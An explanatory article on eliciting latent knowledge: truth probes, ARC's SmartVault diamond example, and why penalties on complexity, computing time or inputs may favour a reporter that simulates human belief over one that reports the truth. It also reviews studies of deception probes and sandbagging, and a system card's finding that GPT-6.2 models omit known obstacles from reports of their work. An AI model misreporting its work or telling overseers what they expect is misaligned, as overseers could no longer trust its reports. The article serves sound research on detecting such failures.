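# Consistency and simplicity penalties for eliciting what a language model knows, and how they fail

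## What a probe is asked to report, and the two answers it can learn

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. As it processes an input, it computes many thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, which can carry information that never appears in its output. Latent knowledge is information that a model uses in its computation but does not necessarily state. To elicit it, researchers train a reporter, an additional component that answers questions based on the model's internal state. The simplest reporter is a probe, a small, usually linear classifier that extracts one piece of information from the activations, such as whether the sentence the model just processed is true.

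Probes are trained on examples with answers that normally come from people, so a probe may learn to give the answers people would give. On most questions this makes no difference, but it matters where the model has information that people lack, and those are the questions for which anyone would want a probe. Much of the research on the problem therefore adds training penalties for complexity, computing time, or contradictory answers, in the hope of steering the probe towards what the model represents as true.

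### A linear probe written out

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of activations for each word or word fragment. Let h be one such list, with d numbers in it. A linear probe has one weight for each activation, collected in a list w, and a constant b. It computes a score and turns the score into a probability:

z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

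p = σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ, the sigmoid, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and p stands for the probability that the statement is true. Each training statement has a label y, which is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". The label loss measures how badly p misses it:

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Suppose a toy model has three activations, h = (2, −1, 0.5), and a probe has weights w = (1, 0.5, −1) and b = 0. The score is 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, so p is about 0.73. The loss is about 0.31 if the label is "true" and about 1.31 if it is "false". Training repeatedly adjusts the weights a little to lower the average loss over many labelled statements. For a single statement, the slope of the loss is (p − y)h, so a "true" label moves the weights in the direction of h, and the probe then gives a higher score to this statement and to others with similar activations.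 Truth enters the calculation only through y, so if y records what a person believed, training fits the probe to that person's beliefs.

Probes in current research look much like this one. *LUMOS* (2026) pairs each question with one correct answer and one incorrect answer, usually a mistake the model itself had generated. It trains a separate probe for every layer on the activations at the last token (a word or word fragment) of each answer, then keeps the layer with the best AUROC on a development set. AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a random true case above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

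The obvious alternative to a probe is to ask the model. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) compares a linear classifier with a method called P(True), which prompts the model to judge a statement by choosing A for correct or B for incorrect. The score is the probability the model assigns to A divided by the total it assigns to A and B. With 0.3 on A and 0.1 on B, the score is 0.75. P(True) depends on what the model is disposed to say, and it can disagree with a probe, which depends on what someone can decode from the model's internal activations.

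*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 probe that read the layer 12 activations of Llama-3-8B, a small open model, and distinguished true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy. The 2026 work concludes that a model can give a wrong answer even when it could tell what was right. That seems correct, but the result doesn't show whether the probe learned to report what is true or what an informed person would call true. The test statements were unambiguous truths and lies that people can check for themselves, so both labels would be the same for each statement, and we would expect 94% accuracy from a probe that had learned either.

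### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), the first technical report of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), illustrates this difficulty with an invented example. A building called the SmartVault protects a diamond. Together, its sensors and actuators are too complicated for the owner to operate, so an AI system runs them. The system's core is a predictor that takes the camera's observations and a possible sequence of actions and outputs what the camera will show afterwards. People rate predicted videos, another model learns to predict their ratings, and the system searches for an action sequence whose predicted video gets a high predicted rating.

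Some action sequences produce a video that shows the diamond is safe when it isn't. A fake might be on the pedestal, or someone might have tampered with the camera. The search scores sequences using only the video, so it rates these as highly as ones that protect the diamond. The owner could install more cameras, and Christiano and colleagues agree that independent sensors are a good idea. But they are unwilling to rely on extra sensors, partly because sufficiently sophisticated plans may defeat any given set of sensors, and partly because the owner would then be adding sensors to protect the diamond from the owner's own security system.

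Their alternative uses what the predictor must already have computed about what happened. If it correctly predicts that the camera will keep showing a diamond because a robber is about to tamper with the camera, then the tampering is represented somewhere in its computation. So they attach a reporter to the predictor as a second output that shares its internal state, and ask it questions such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. For training data, they imagine a weak AI operating the vault, so that people can follow everything that happens and any tampering is obvious. They hope for easy-to-hard generalisation, in which a reporter trained on easy questions with reliable labels also answers hard ones correctly. ARC's announcement of the work describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

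### Two reporters with the same label loss

To find out whether the hope is justified, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the humans each reason with a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a network of variables, with arrows showing which variables depend on which others. It can be used to compute the probabilities of the unobserved variables' values given the observed ones. The two nets need not use the same variables. A human's net might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country", while the predictor's might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there.

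Training could produce a direct translator, a reporter that finds the diamond's location in the predictor's variables and answers with whichever of the human's options covers that location. It could also produce a human simulator, which takes only the actions and the video from the predictor and works out what a human would conclude from seeing them. The table compares how the two reporters answer the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

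| What happens | In the training set? | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in plain view | Yes | No | No | No |
| A robber takes it after clumsy, visible tampering | Yes | No | No | No |
| A robber takes it after tampering no human could detect | No | No reliable label | No | Yes |

The reporters differ only in the last row, which is missing from the training set because nobody can label it reliably. They give the same answers on everything else, so any loss computed from answers and labels is equal for both, and more examples of the same kind cannot separate them. Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious which reporter training would find, and they consider that enough to reject the plan. They also set aside labelling errors, which would favour the human simulator because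 it copies the errors and so fits the labels better.

A human simulator would leave the owner with the original problem. The search would still favour any plan that fools a human observer, and the reporter would report that all is well.

The same report describes three ways to get better labels. In the first, a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels the outcome using inside knowledge. Suppose the camera has a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9, while an observer who thinks of 12, 90 and 17 sees nothing wrong. A reporter that copies the observer gets the label wrong. A reporter that makes the best inference it can with human concepts checks all hundred and gets the label right, but it still misses an attack that depends on physics no human understands.

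The second proposal gives people AI assistants to extend their understanding, so that they can stage and label subtler attacks. Teaching people everything the predictor has learned might take far more computation than training the predictor did, and a simulator of the better-informed human still fails on anything people can't be taught with the available computation. In the third proposal, people adopt whatever changes to their own Bayes net best predict the next part of the video. In the worst case, the best net has no variable for "diamond" or "robber", and then it is unclear how anyone could use it to label a question about diamonds.

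The vault example applies fairly directly to language models. Christiano and colleagues worry that as these models improve, it will become harder to tell whether their words explain their own beliefs or merely predict what a human would say. A linear probe is much too small to simulate a person, but it may not need to. A model trained on human writing could well represent what people tend to believe, since that helps it predict what they write. A probe could then read those beliefs from the activations as easily as it reads the truth.

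### Label loss plus a penalty

If the labels cannot choose between the two reporters, something else has to. The usual candidate is a regulariser, a penalty added to the training loss to favour some solutions over others that fit the labels equally well. Write R for the regulariser and λ for the penalty weight, the number that sets how much the penalty counts against the fit to the labels. Training then looks for the reporter with the lowest value of

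total loss = label loss + λ × R(reporter)

For the direct translator and the human simulator on error-free labels, the first term is the same and cancels:

total loss of the human simulator − total loss of the direct translator = λ × [R(human simulator) − R(direct translator)]

The reporter with the smaller R therefore has the smaller total for every λ above zero. The size of λ matters when the labels contain errors or several penalties compete. R might count the reporter's parameters or computing steps, or score how consistent its answers to different questions are. It has to depend on something other than whether each answer matches its label, because the two reporters are identical in that respect.

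Regularisers are routine in machine learning, mostly to keep a model from fitting accidents of its training set. A probe can do this when it has thousands of activations as inputs and only a few thousand examples, and an L2 penalty on the sum of its squared weights limits the problem. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) used an L2 penalty to train probes on 7,227 trivia questions, with C = 0.001. By the usual convention C is the inverse of the penalty weight, so this penalty is heavy.

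The same study also guarded against probes that exploit shallow features of the text. It included a baseline built from word statistics and the lengths of questions and answers, without access to the activations, to test how well those features alone would do. This helps check whether a probe reads anything internal, but it was not designed to distinguish a probe that reads what the model represents as true from one that reads what people would say. An L2 penalty doesn't obviously favour either one. ARC's proposal requires more of a regulariser than this ordinary use does, because R has to be lower for the direct translator in particular.

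### A standard that one counterexample defeats

ARC judges each proposal through a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker describes a situation in which it might fail. The builder then says what the desired reporter would do in that situation, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that the training could produce instead. The builder may reply that the situation is inconsistent or that the strategy would still find the desired reporter. If the reply fails, the builder has to propose another strategy.

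The breaker's situation does not have to be likely. Christiano and colleagues admit that a real network will be messier than inference in a Bayes net. But they argue that a predictor could conceivably work that way, at least in part, and that a strategy meant to work whatever the predictor has learned must not fail in that case. They also require the whole procedure to take only a little more computation than training the same system without the safeguard.

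ARC gives two reasons for such a strict standard. First, a method that relies on AI systems being unable to outsmart people may break down soon after the systems reach human level, perhaps with little warning and little time to find a replacement. Second, working through simple cases on paper is faster than running experiments on messy real systems, so it may be easier to make progress on the worst case. However, the standard can rule out methods that would have worked on every system anyone goes on to build. ARC seems aware of this, and writes that even some of the simplest approaches had not been thoroughly tried and would probably play a role in a practical attempt.

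Training a probe on Llama-3-8B and measuring its accuracy on new statements is a different test, which shows how often the method works on an existing model. High accuracy there does not rebut a counterexample about a far larger predictor. ARC's rejection of a penalty means that someone can coherently describe a case in which the penalty favours the wrong reporter. It does not include an estimate of how often that failure would occur.

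### When a model "knows" something

For the breaker to win, it is not enough that the reporter gives a wrong answer. The predictor might simply be mistaken. The breaker has to argue that the answer was bad although the model knew better, and Christiano and colleagues give informal conditions for saying so:

- The model understands the question. It is sufficient, for example, that it can predict how humans would answer almost any hypothetical question about what the words mean.
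- The answer is unambiguously wrong. Usually this means that the question concerns something concrete in the world, and that the situation is a central example and no borderline case.
- The model knows that the answer is wrong. This is most likely when it correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event while claiming that the event did not occur.

The fake diamond example meets all of these conditions. The predictor predicts that the camera will show a diamond because its own plan puts a convincing fake on the pedestal. A reporter that says the real diamond is still there gives a clearly false answer to a straightforward question. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" calls this the narrow version of the problem and sets aside deeply confusing situations and borderline cases.

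When a probe recovers the truth of a statement from a layer's activations, it shows that the information is present there in a form that a weighted sum can pick out. It does not show that the rest of the model uses that information, which ARC's last condition requires, since the model has to rely on the event to get its consequences right. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* uses the term "latent knowledge" more loosely still, estimating a model's latent knowledge of a question from how consistent its answers are over repeated samples, with no reference to activations.

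A recent case shows how hard the conditions are to apply in practice. In November 2026 OpenAI released two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception". Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the card's summary, which reports that both models performed similarly to the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to "omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI said it was investigating the causes, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

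These models surely understand the concrete question of whether something blocked the work, but the last condition is doubtful. A report that leaves out an obstacle doesn't deny that it existed, and a model that met the obstacle early in a long task may no longer represent it when it writes the report. The omissions also appear in the models' ordinary written output, and no one had trained a reporter on their activations, so they aren't evidence of either a direct translator or a human simulator. They do show where a reporter would be useful. Someone who received such a report could use a reporter to check whether the model had met an obstacle, if they had some reason to think the reporter was a direct translator.

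## Penalties on complexity, computing time and the activations a reporter reads

Christiano and colleagues try four quantities that might be lower for the direct translator than for the human simulator: how complex the reporter is, how long it takes to answer, how late in the predictor's computation its inputs appear, and how many other predictors it would work with. For each, they describe a case where a bad reporter gets the lower penalty. Some of the counterexamples are weaker than others, and ARC still thought the ideas about computing time and late inputs were worth pursuing.

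### Complexity

In its pseudocode, ARC measures the reporter's complexity by the sum of its squared parameters, but notes that this is probably not the most realistic choice. Other ways to discourage complexity include weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, and early stopping, which ends training before the reporter can become elaborate.

The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think about the vault: the concepts, how they depend on each other, a procedure for inference, and a way to extract the video from the predictor's state. The direct translator only needs to define each human concept in terms of the predictor's variables, which seems shorter. A designer could favor the translator further by training a separate reporter for a single question, such as whether the diamond is in the room. The translator then has to define only a few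 concepts, while the simulator still needs most of the human model. If the designer could trust that reporter's answer, they could require a more general reporter to agree with it.

A complexity penalty can fail because the translator's complexity can keep growing as the predictor gets larger, while the simulator's depends only on the size of the human's Bayes net. Suppose the question is how many people are in a room. If the predictor reasons about rigid bodies, the translator has to define a person in terms of rigid bodies. If it reasons about molecules, atoms or fields, the definition may get longer at each step until it is longer than the entire human model. Christiano and colleagues concede that this example isn't very realistic and that the physical world has only finite complexity. But they find it plausible that translation is already complicated for existing neural networks, whose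 inner workings are hard to follow.

### The Game of Life

They make the argument precise using the Game of Life, John Conway's grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three, and every other cell dies or stays dead. The predictor applies these rules and keeps a probability distribution over complete histories of the grid.

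The humans in this world observe only the number of live cells in each 1,000 × 1,000 block, and they explain the counts with a theory of objects. Type D objects have size 5 and move diagonally, while type E objects have size 13 and move along a row or column. An "Active" region grows and shrinks at random and emits a type D object on 2% of steps.

Suppose someone asks how likely a D is to be at a certain place at a certain time. The direct translator looks up the cell pattern that corresponds to D and adds up the probability of the predictor's histories that contain the pattern at that place and time. The human simulator converts each history into block counts, infers which objects a person would believe in after seeing those counts, and adds up the probability of a D.

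Most of these steps are simple for both reporters, so the comparison depends on the translator's list of cell patterns and the simulator's list of object behaviours. For a five-cell D, both entries are tiny. If D were instead a moving pattern that filled a million cells, its entry in the human theory would hardly change, since it would still give only a size, a speed and how often Active regions emit it. The translator's entry would have to specify which of the million cells are alive, which takes up to a million bits. The same is true of computing time if human observations become coarser as objects get larger, as Christiano and colleagues assume. The translator has to compare every cell to find the pattern, while human inference uses only the counts.

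A huge pattern that follows a short rule wouldn't need a million bits to describe, though, so the counterexample only works if human concepts correspond to large, irregular patterns in the predictor. Nobody knows how often a language model represents something like a diamond this way.

### Computing time

A human simulator has to reason through the human's Bayes net to answer even one question, while a direct translator might just look up the answer. This suggests penalizing the time the reporter takes per question, or strictly limiting its computation.

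If the predictor has 10¹³ variables, however, a translator may have to read and combine many of them, and its running time grows with the predictor, as its length did. A penalty on computing time would then fail if the human simulator ran in constant time, but ARC's simulator makes the best inference it can, and hard inference problems can use any amount of computation. The predictor has already done its own inference about the same events, so a translator can reuse the results, while a simulator has to start again. The translator's advantage might even grow with the size of the predictor.

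ARC replies that the training questions may be too easy for the advantage to matter. The simulator only has to match the labels, and it isn't clear that any label depends on solving a problem for which exact inference is hopeless, such as recovering a message from its encrypted form. The encrypted message could defeat the direct translator too. A designer would need a training set full of hard inference problems on which translation was the easiest way to save time. Christiano and colleagues can't rule out that someone could build one, and they find this counterexample much less discouraging than the one about complexity. They also suggest that checking for odd correlations between answers could add some of the missing difficulty.

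### Reading early or late in the computation

The predicted video is the last thing the predictor computes. A reporter that reads it is suspicious, since a direct translator could read the variables for the diamond itself, which come earlier. So ARC considers charging the reporter for all the computation that goes into the activations it reads:

R = cost of computing the activations it reads + cost of the reporter's own steps

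The second term is necessary because otherwise the reporter could read only the predictor's inputs and redo the whole computation for free.

Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and the screen rips long after the robber leaves. The direct translator can answer that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has computed that the theft happens. The human simulator can't answer until the predictor has also computed whether the screen will rip, because what a person would believe depends on it.

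In the counterexample, the order is reversed. A very competent robber first tampers with the camera so that it will always show a diamond, and will go through with the theft only if nobody can detect it. After the tampering, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether the robber will take it is still undecided. A reporter can save time by stopping as soon as it finds an argument that the diamond will be there or that people will think so. If this shortcut ever saves time on the training set, the penalty favours it, and the reporter will then say the diamond is safe even when the robber has tampered with the camera and stolen it.

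Unlike a pure human simulator, this bad reporter translates directly in many situations and uses the shortcut only in some, so it must contain a direct translator somewhere. Christiano and colleagues see this as a promising start, since it might be possible to separate the translator from the shortcuts around it. They think it is plausible, though less than 50% likely, that better penalties would force a typical bad reporter into this form.

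In a language model the nearest equivalent is a preference for probes on earlier layers, and two recent experiments give conflicting evidence on whether it helps. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with sentences like "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new affirmative sentences. On negated sentences like "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the same probes had an AUROC near 0 in layers 4 to 10, so they ranked false sentences above true ones. We would expect this if the early layers represent whether the city and the country belong together, and the "not" has yet to have its effect. The problem disappears in the middle layers. A penalty on late activations would pick an early probe that fails on negated sentences, because later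 probes are hardly more accurate on affirmative sentences like those used in training.

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) found a case where an early layer is better. A prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu trained probes for the true bit on ally trials only, where the truth and the prescribed answer are always the same. For a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned through rewards to lie on every rival trial, the final-layer probe had an average AUROC of 0.006 on those trials, almost perfectly backwards. Probes trained in the same way on earlier layers reached 1.000. The prompt states the bit, so the early layers may just hold a copy of it. The truth would then be available before the answer a probe could confuse it with, whereas with the negated cities the confusing feature comes first.

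### Fitting one predictor only

A direct translator is specific to one predictor. It might answer a question by checking whether variable 38 equals variable 187, and its answers would be meaningless for a predictor in which those variables represent something else. The human simulator only needs to find the video, so it works with any predictor that represents the video in the same way. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider penalizing a reporter according to the logarithm of the number of predictors it works well with.

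Nobody can count predictors, so their pseudocode searches for one alternative. Write θ for a predictor's parameters and φ for the reporter's, and let

L(θ) = inconsistency between predictor θ and the reporter + ‖θ‖²

R = L(θ of the real predictor) − lowest L(θ) found + ‖φ‖²

Here ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared parameters. If gradient descent finds a much simpler predictor that still fits the reporter's answers, the reporter wasn't specific to the real predictor and gets a large penalty. The idea has some justification, because a detailed translator contains a lot of information about the predictor, so the translator's parameters could also help specify it. The predictor and translator together might then take fewer parameters than the predictor and a simulator.

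A bad reporter can get around this by memorising the real predictor. Before each answer it makes one random spot check, gives nonsense if the check fails, and otherwise simulates a human. It then works with only one predictor and does hardly any extra computation. Memorising the predictor takes parameters, but not many if the predictor is easy to describe. In the Game of Life, for example, a few rules govern any number of cells. A realistic predictor also needs information about which starting arrangements are likely, including arrangements of atoms that make up people, and that information isn't simple. ARC doubts that this is enough to make the penalty work, but does not consider the question fully settled.

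### Reading fewer activations, or compressing them

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for better ideas. Its *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and $274,000 in awards. Two entrants tried to repair the penalty on reporters that fit many predictors by extending it to reporters that could easily be converted into ones that do. ARC answered that the spot-checking reporter could be scrambled until converting it was as hard as learning a human simulator from scratch. If translation is demanding enough, the scrambled reporter still incurs a smaller penalty than one that translates.

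Several prize-winning proposals limited how much of the predictor the reporter could read. If the reporter chooses activations as it goes, the plan fails again in the case of the competent robber, because the reporter may need only a few activations to work out what people will believe, but many more to work out what happened. The designer could instead fix a small set of activations for each question. That would work in the Game of Life, where the relevant cells are the ones near the location the question is about. But a predictor might store its knowledge as a list of sentences in some internal language, in whatever order it inferred them, and then no fixed set of positions would reliably contain the facts about the diamond.

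The remaining option is to train many reporters on random subsets of the activations and hope that some subsets are enough for translation but not for simulation. Suppose translation needs 1,000 particular activations and simulation needs only ten. For all 1,000 to be kept even 37% of the time, the designer has to keep each activation with probability 0.999. All ten that simulation needs are then kept 99% of the time. In ARC's counterexample, simulation likewise needs far fewer activations than translation, so nearly every subset that permits translation also permits simulation.

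Other entrants proposed compressing the predictor's state before the reporter sees it, keeping enough to answer a large set of questions but too little to reconstruct the video. They hoped that a reporter without the video couldn't predict what a human would think of it. But the compressor has access to the video, so it can simulate the human, predict which answers a person would give and how confidently, and store only those predictions. This is a better compression than any that supports direct translation, because it discards everything in the predictor's state that has no meaning to a human. The obvious way to do this requires listing every possible world, so it may not be feasible, and the Alignment Research Center counts its feasibility as a further pessimistic assumption. The center expects the best practical compressor to translate directly in some places and imitate humans in others.

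One proposal addresses the original objection, that translation gets longer as predictors grow, by training a series of predictors, each slightly more capable than the last, and penalising only the change from one reporter to the next. Translation may well be the simplest strategy for the first, weak predictor, and small updates to it might then incur a smaller penalty than switching to simulation. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that acquires a second way of predicting the world, such as reasoning about individual cells after it has reasoned about gliders. The reporter needs a complete new translation for the new method, even if that method contributes little at first, and adding a human simulator may incur a smaller penalty.

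### What a squared-weight penalty favours in a probe

ARC's counterexamples involve reporters that can reason at length, which a linear probe can't do. A probe that reads 4,096 activations has 4,096 weights and a constant, and it takes the same number of steps whatever their values, so a penalty on computing time can't favor one probe over another on the same layer. The penalty on squared weights can favor one, and which one it favors matters if the model represents popular beliefs as well as the truth.

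Take the average activations for statements labelled "true" and for statements labelled "false", and let δ be the difference between them, with length s. A probe with weights w separates the two averages by a score gap of w·δ. This can never exceed ‖w‖ × s, and it reaches that value only when w points along δ. So a gap of m requires weights of length at least m/s, and the penalty is at least

(m/s)² = m²/s²

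Suppose the probe needs a gap of 6, so that true statements score +3 and false ones −3. It then assigns them probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, and its label loss is about 0.05 per statement. If the model represents truth along a direction where the classes are 1 apart, the penalty for reading truth is 36. If it represents the labellers' opinion along another direction where the classes are 3 apart, the penalty for reading opinion is 4. Both readings fit error-free labels equally well, but the penalty is nine times larger for truth, so it favours opinion. The penalty favours the more salient feature, meaning the one the activations represent more strongly, whether or not that feature is truth.

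The penalised probe would use both features. If the two directions are at right angles and agree throughout the training set, δ = (1, 3), with squared length 10. The weights that produce a gap of 6 with the smallest penalty are 6 × (1, 3)/10 = (0.6, 1.8), with a penalty of only 3.6. Truth then contributes 0.6 to the gap and opinion contributes 5.4. For a true statement that the labellers would call false, the score is 0.3 − 2.7 = −2.4, so the probe gives it an 8% chance of being true. A stronger penalty doesn't help, because it shrinks both weights but leaves them in the ratio 1 to 3.

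Whitening rescales the activations so that no direction is more salient than another, which removes an L2 penalty's preference for salient features. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) tested it on probes that distinguish factual from hallucinated answers. Across three models and three datasets, it lowered the mean AUROC of an L2-penalised probe from 0.952 to 0.790. They attribute the drop to noise, because whitening also magnifies thousands of directions that hardly vary and contain nothing useful. The preference for salient features seems to be part of why the penalty works at all when examples are scarce.

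Weight decay can also determine which rule a network learns. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on a task where several rules work equally well on familiar data. Without weight decay, 18 of 30 one-layer models learned a rule based on the first symbol, which did poorly on unfamiliar data. With it, every one-layer model learned to compare the counts of the symbols. Two-layer models tended to learn a third rule, based on how the symbols nest. Weight decay therefore favoured one rule consistently, but which one depended on what that network could represent with small weights.

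### Control tasks and description length

Researchers were arguing about how powerful a probe should be before anyone built probes for truth. Around 2019, most of those working on probes were testing whether a language model's activations represented grammar, and they worried that a powerful probe might learn the grammar on its own instead of reading it from the activations. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested for this by giving every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag and training a second probe to predict those tags. Because the tags are random, the second probe can only succeed by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang called the gap between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on this control task the probe's selectivity.

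On activations from ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe got 97.2% of real tags right and 71.2% of random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network with a hidden layer, scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The MLP's extra tenth of a point on the real task is therefore very little evidence about ELMo. Hewitt and Liang then tried several ways to limit the probes' complexity. Restricting the linear probe's weight matrix to rank 10, which limits it to ten combinations of activations, raised selectivity to 33.0 with almost no loss of accuracy. Weight decay and smaller training sets also helped at some settings. Early stopping did not help, nor did dropout, a popular method that randomly switches off inputs during training.

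Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with a length in bits. Alice has the activations and the tags, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the tags in as short a message as possible. If she uses a probe to compress them, the message has to pay for the probe as well. In their variational code, the expected length is

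KL(β‖α) − E[Σ log₂ p(tag | activations)]

Alice and Bob agree in advance on a distribution α over probe weights, and training finds another, β. The KL term measures how far β has moved from α, so weights that need precise and unusual values make the message longer. The second term is the number of bits Alice needs to send the tags with the probe's help. In the online code, Alice sends the first 0.1% of the tags without a probe. Both sides then train the same probe on those tags, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next portion. They repeat this for the remaining tags, so Alice never has to send the probe itself. The message is shorter when the probe can learn from few examples.

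| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / random tags | Variational code, real / random (kilobits) | Online code, real / random (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% / 96.3% | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

On layer 0, the MLP probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, yet the random tags took far more bits to encode. The two codes give very similar results, although they account for the probe in different ways.

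Both methods are still in use. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses description-length probes. *Excess Separability* (2026), which tests whether models saw benchmark questions in training, uses two controls, random labels and the best classifier anyone can build from surface differences between the texts. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that a probe's success on random labels comes entirely from the probe and not from the activations. Its own method scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it look unselective, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

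The more basic difficulty in choosing between a direct translator and a human simulator is that neither one memorises. If the model represents both truth and popular opinion, a probe for either will easily beat a random-label control. The probe for opinion may even have the shorter description. If α is a standard normal distribution, the number of bits needed to state the weights grows with their squared length, as ‖w‖²/(2 ln 2). The truth reading from the example above, with a penalty of 36, then takes about 26 bits, and the opinion reading about 3.

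A more targeted control would help. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will work when patched into another run. Activations from earlier positions work more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising position. To measure what a probe achieves beyond that, the paper shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes at the layers it focuses on beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on one model and 0.263 on the other. An equivalent control for a truth probe would hold the labellers' opinion fixed and vary the truth, which requires questions on which someone knows the labellers are wrong.

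### How much capacity truth probes need

Recent work mostly finds that extra probe capacity helps little. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) found that linear and MLP probes never differed by more than 0.01 AUROC across 12 combinations of model and dataset. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026), which covers English, Hindi and a mixture of the two, found that MLP probes rarely did much better than linear ones and sometimes did much worse when one class had few examples, probably because they overfitted. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the L2-penalised linear probe matched or beat twelve more elaborate designs, and removing the penalty lowered its AUROC from 0.952 to 0.928.

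So restricting a truth probe to a heavily penalised linear one barely reduces its performance on familiar data, but it is much less clear that the resulting probe detects truth. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained L2-penalised linear probes on four Gemma 3 models instructed to answer either honestly or falsely. The probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.998, but between 29% and 41% of the supposedly deceptive answers were correct because the model had failed to lie. The probes that Kumar checked performed just as well on these answers as on real lies. They may have detected an intention to deceive, or simply the instruction, which is an easier feature to find.

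Kumar also restricted the probes to principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. The AUROC was between 0.61 and 0.80 with one component and at least 0.977 with ten. This shows that the direction of greatest variance is not the best one for detecting deception. Kumar's conclusion that deception isn't a single direction doesn't follow, because any linear probe, including those that scored 0.998, reads a single direction.

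Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, studied which directions a probe should keep. They trained a penalised probe on role-played deception and tested it on other kinds. It scored 0.706 on reports that conceal insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. Probes restricted to about 15 well-chosen principal components, still trained only on role-play, scored 0.929 and 0.832. Choosing the same number of components by variance, or by their weight in the original probe, gave far worse results. The search that found the best components used labelled examples of the new kinds of deception, so the results show that a simple probe that transfers exists, but not how to find it from the role-play labels alone. When a language model chose 19 components from descriptions of what they seemed to represent,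 the probe recovered 78% of the gain on insider trading but only 25% on sandbagging.

More flexible probes don't solve this either. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) compared linear probes with ones that multiply pairs of activations and ones restricted to a two-dimensional subspace. It found only occasional gains. When a model falsely denied having hazardous knowledge, all of these probes scored below 0.2, so they ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. A probe trained on that kind of lie, using the model's activations after a follow-up question about its honesty, reached about 0.95. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) penalized the absolute size of its probes' weights, which pushes many of them to zero. Most of its truth probes for different tasks still pointed more than 60 degrees apart and transferred poorly.

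Jayabahu's ally and rival game contains perhaps the closest real counterpart to ARC's two reporters. On one version of the prompt for Llama-3.1-8B, two L2-penalised probes, one trained on that version and the other on a different one, both got every held-out ally trial right. On the same rival trials, their AUROCs as truth detectors were 0.080 and 0.986. When Jayabahu added rival trials with truthful labels to the training set in the main experiments, the final-layer probes reached an AUROC of 1.000 in all ten configurations, including those where the original probes had read the truth backwards. The new probes also had about twice as many training examples, so the labels may not account for all of the improvement. But the labels gave information about the truth on rival trials that the penalty could not, and they were available only because the experimenter knew the secret bit.

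## Penalties on suspicious correlations between answers

Penalties on complexity, computing time and inputs all depend on how a reporter produces a single answer. Christiano and colleagues also consider comparing its answers across many different inputs. A human simulator gives whatever answer a person would find convincing for each input, without checking that its answers are compatible with one another, so someone who sees many of them together may notice a pattern that no single answer reveals.

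The simplest case is a pair of inputs with almost the same actions and video, where tampering is obvious in one and invisible in the other. If the reporter describes tampering only where it is obvious, it is probably describing what people can see. But such pairs may not exist. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which announced the 2022 contest, requires entrants to handle undetectable tampering that has no similarity a human could understand to any tampering people can detect. Without such pairs, the designer has to look for statistical patterns over many inputs.

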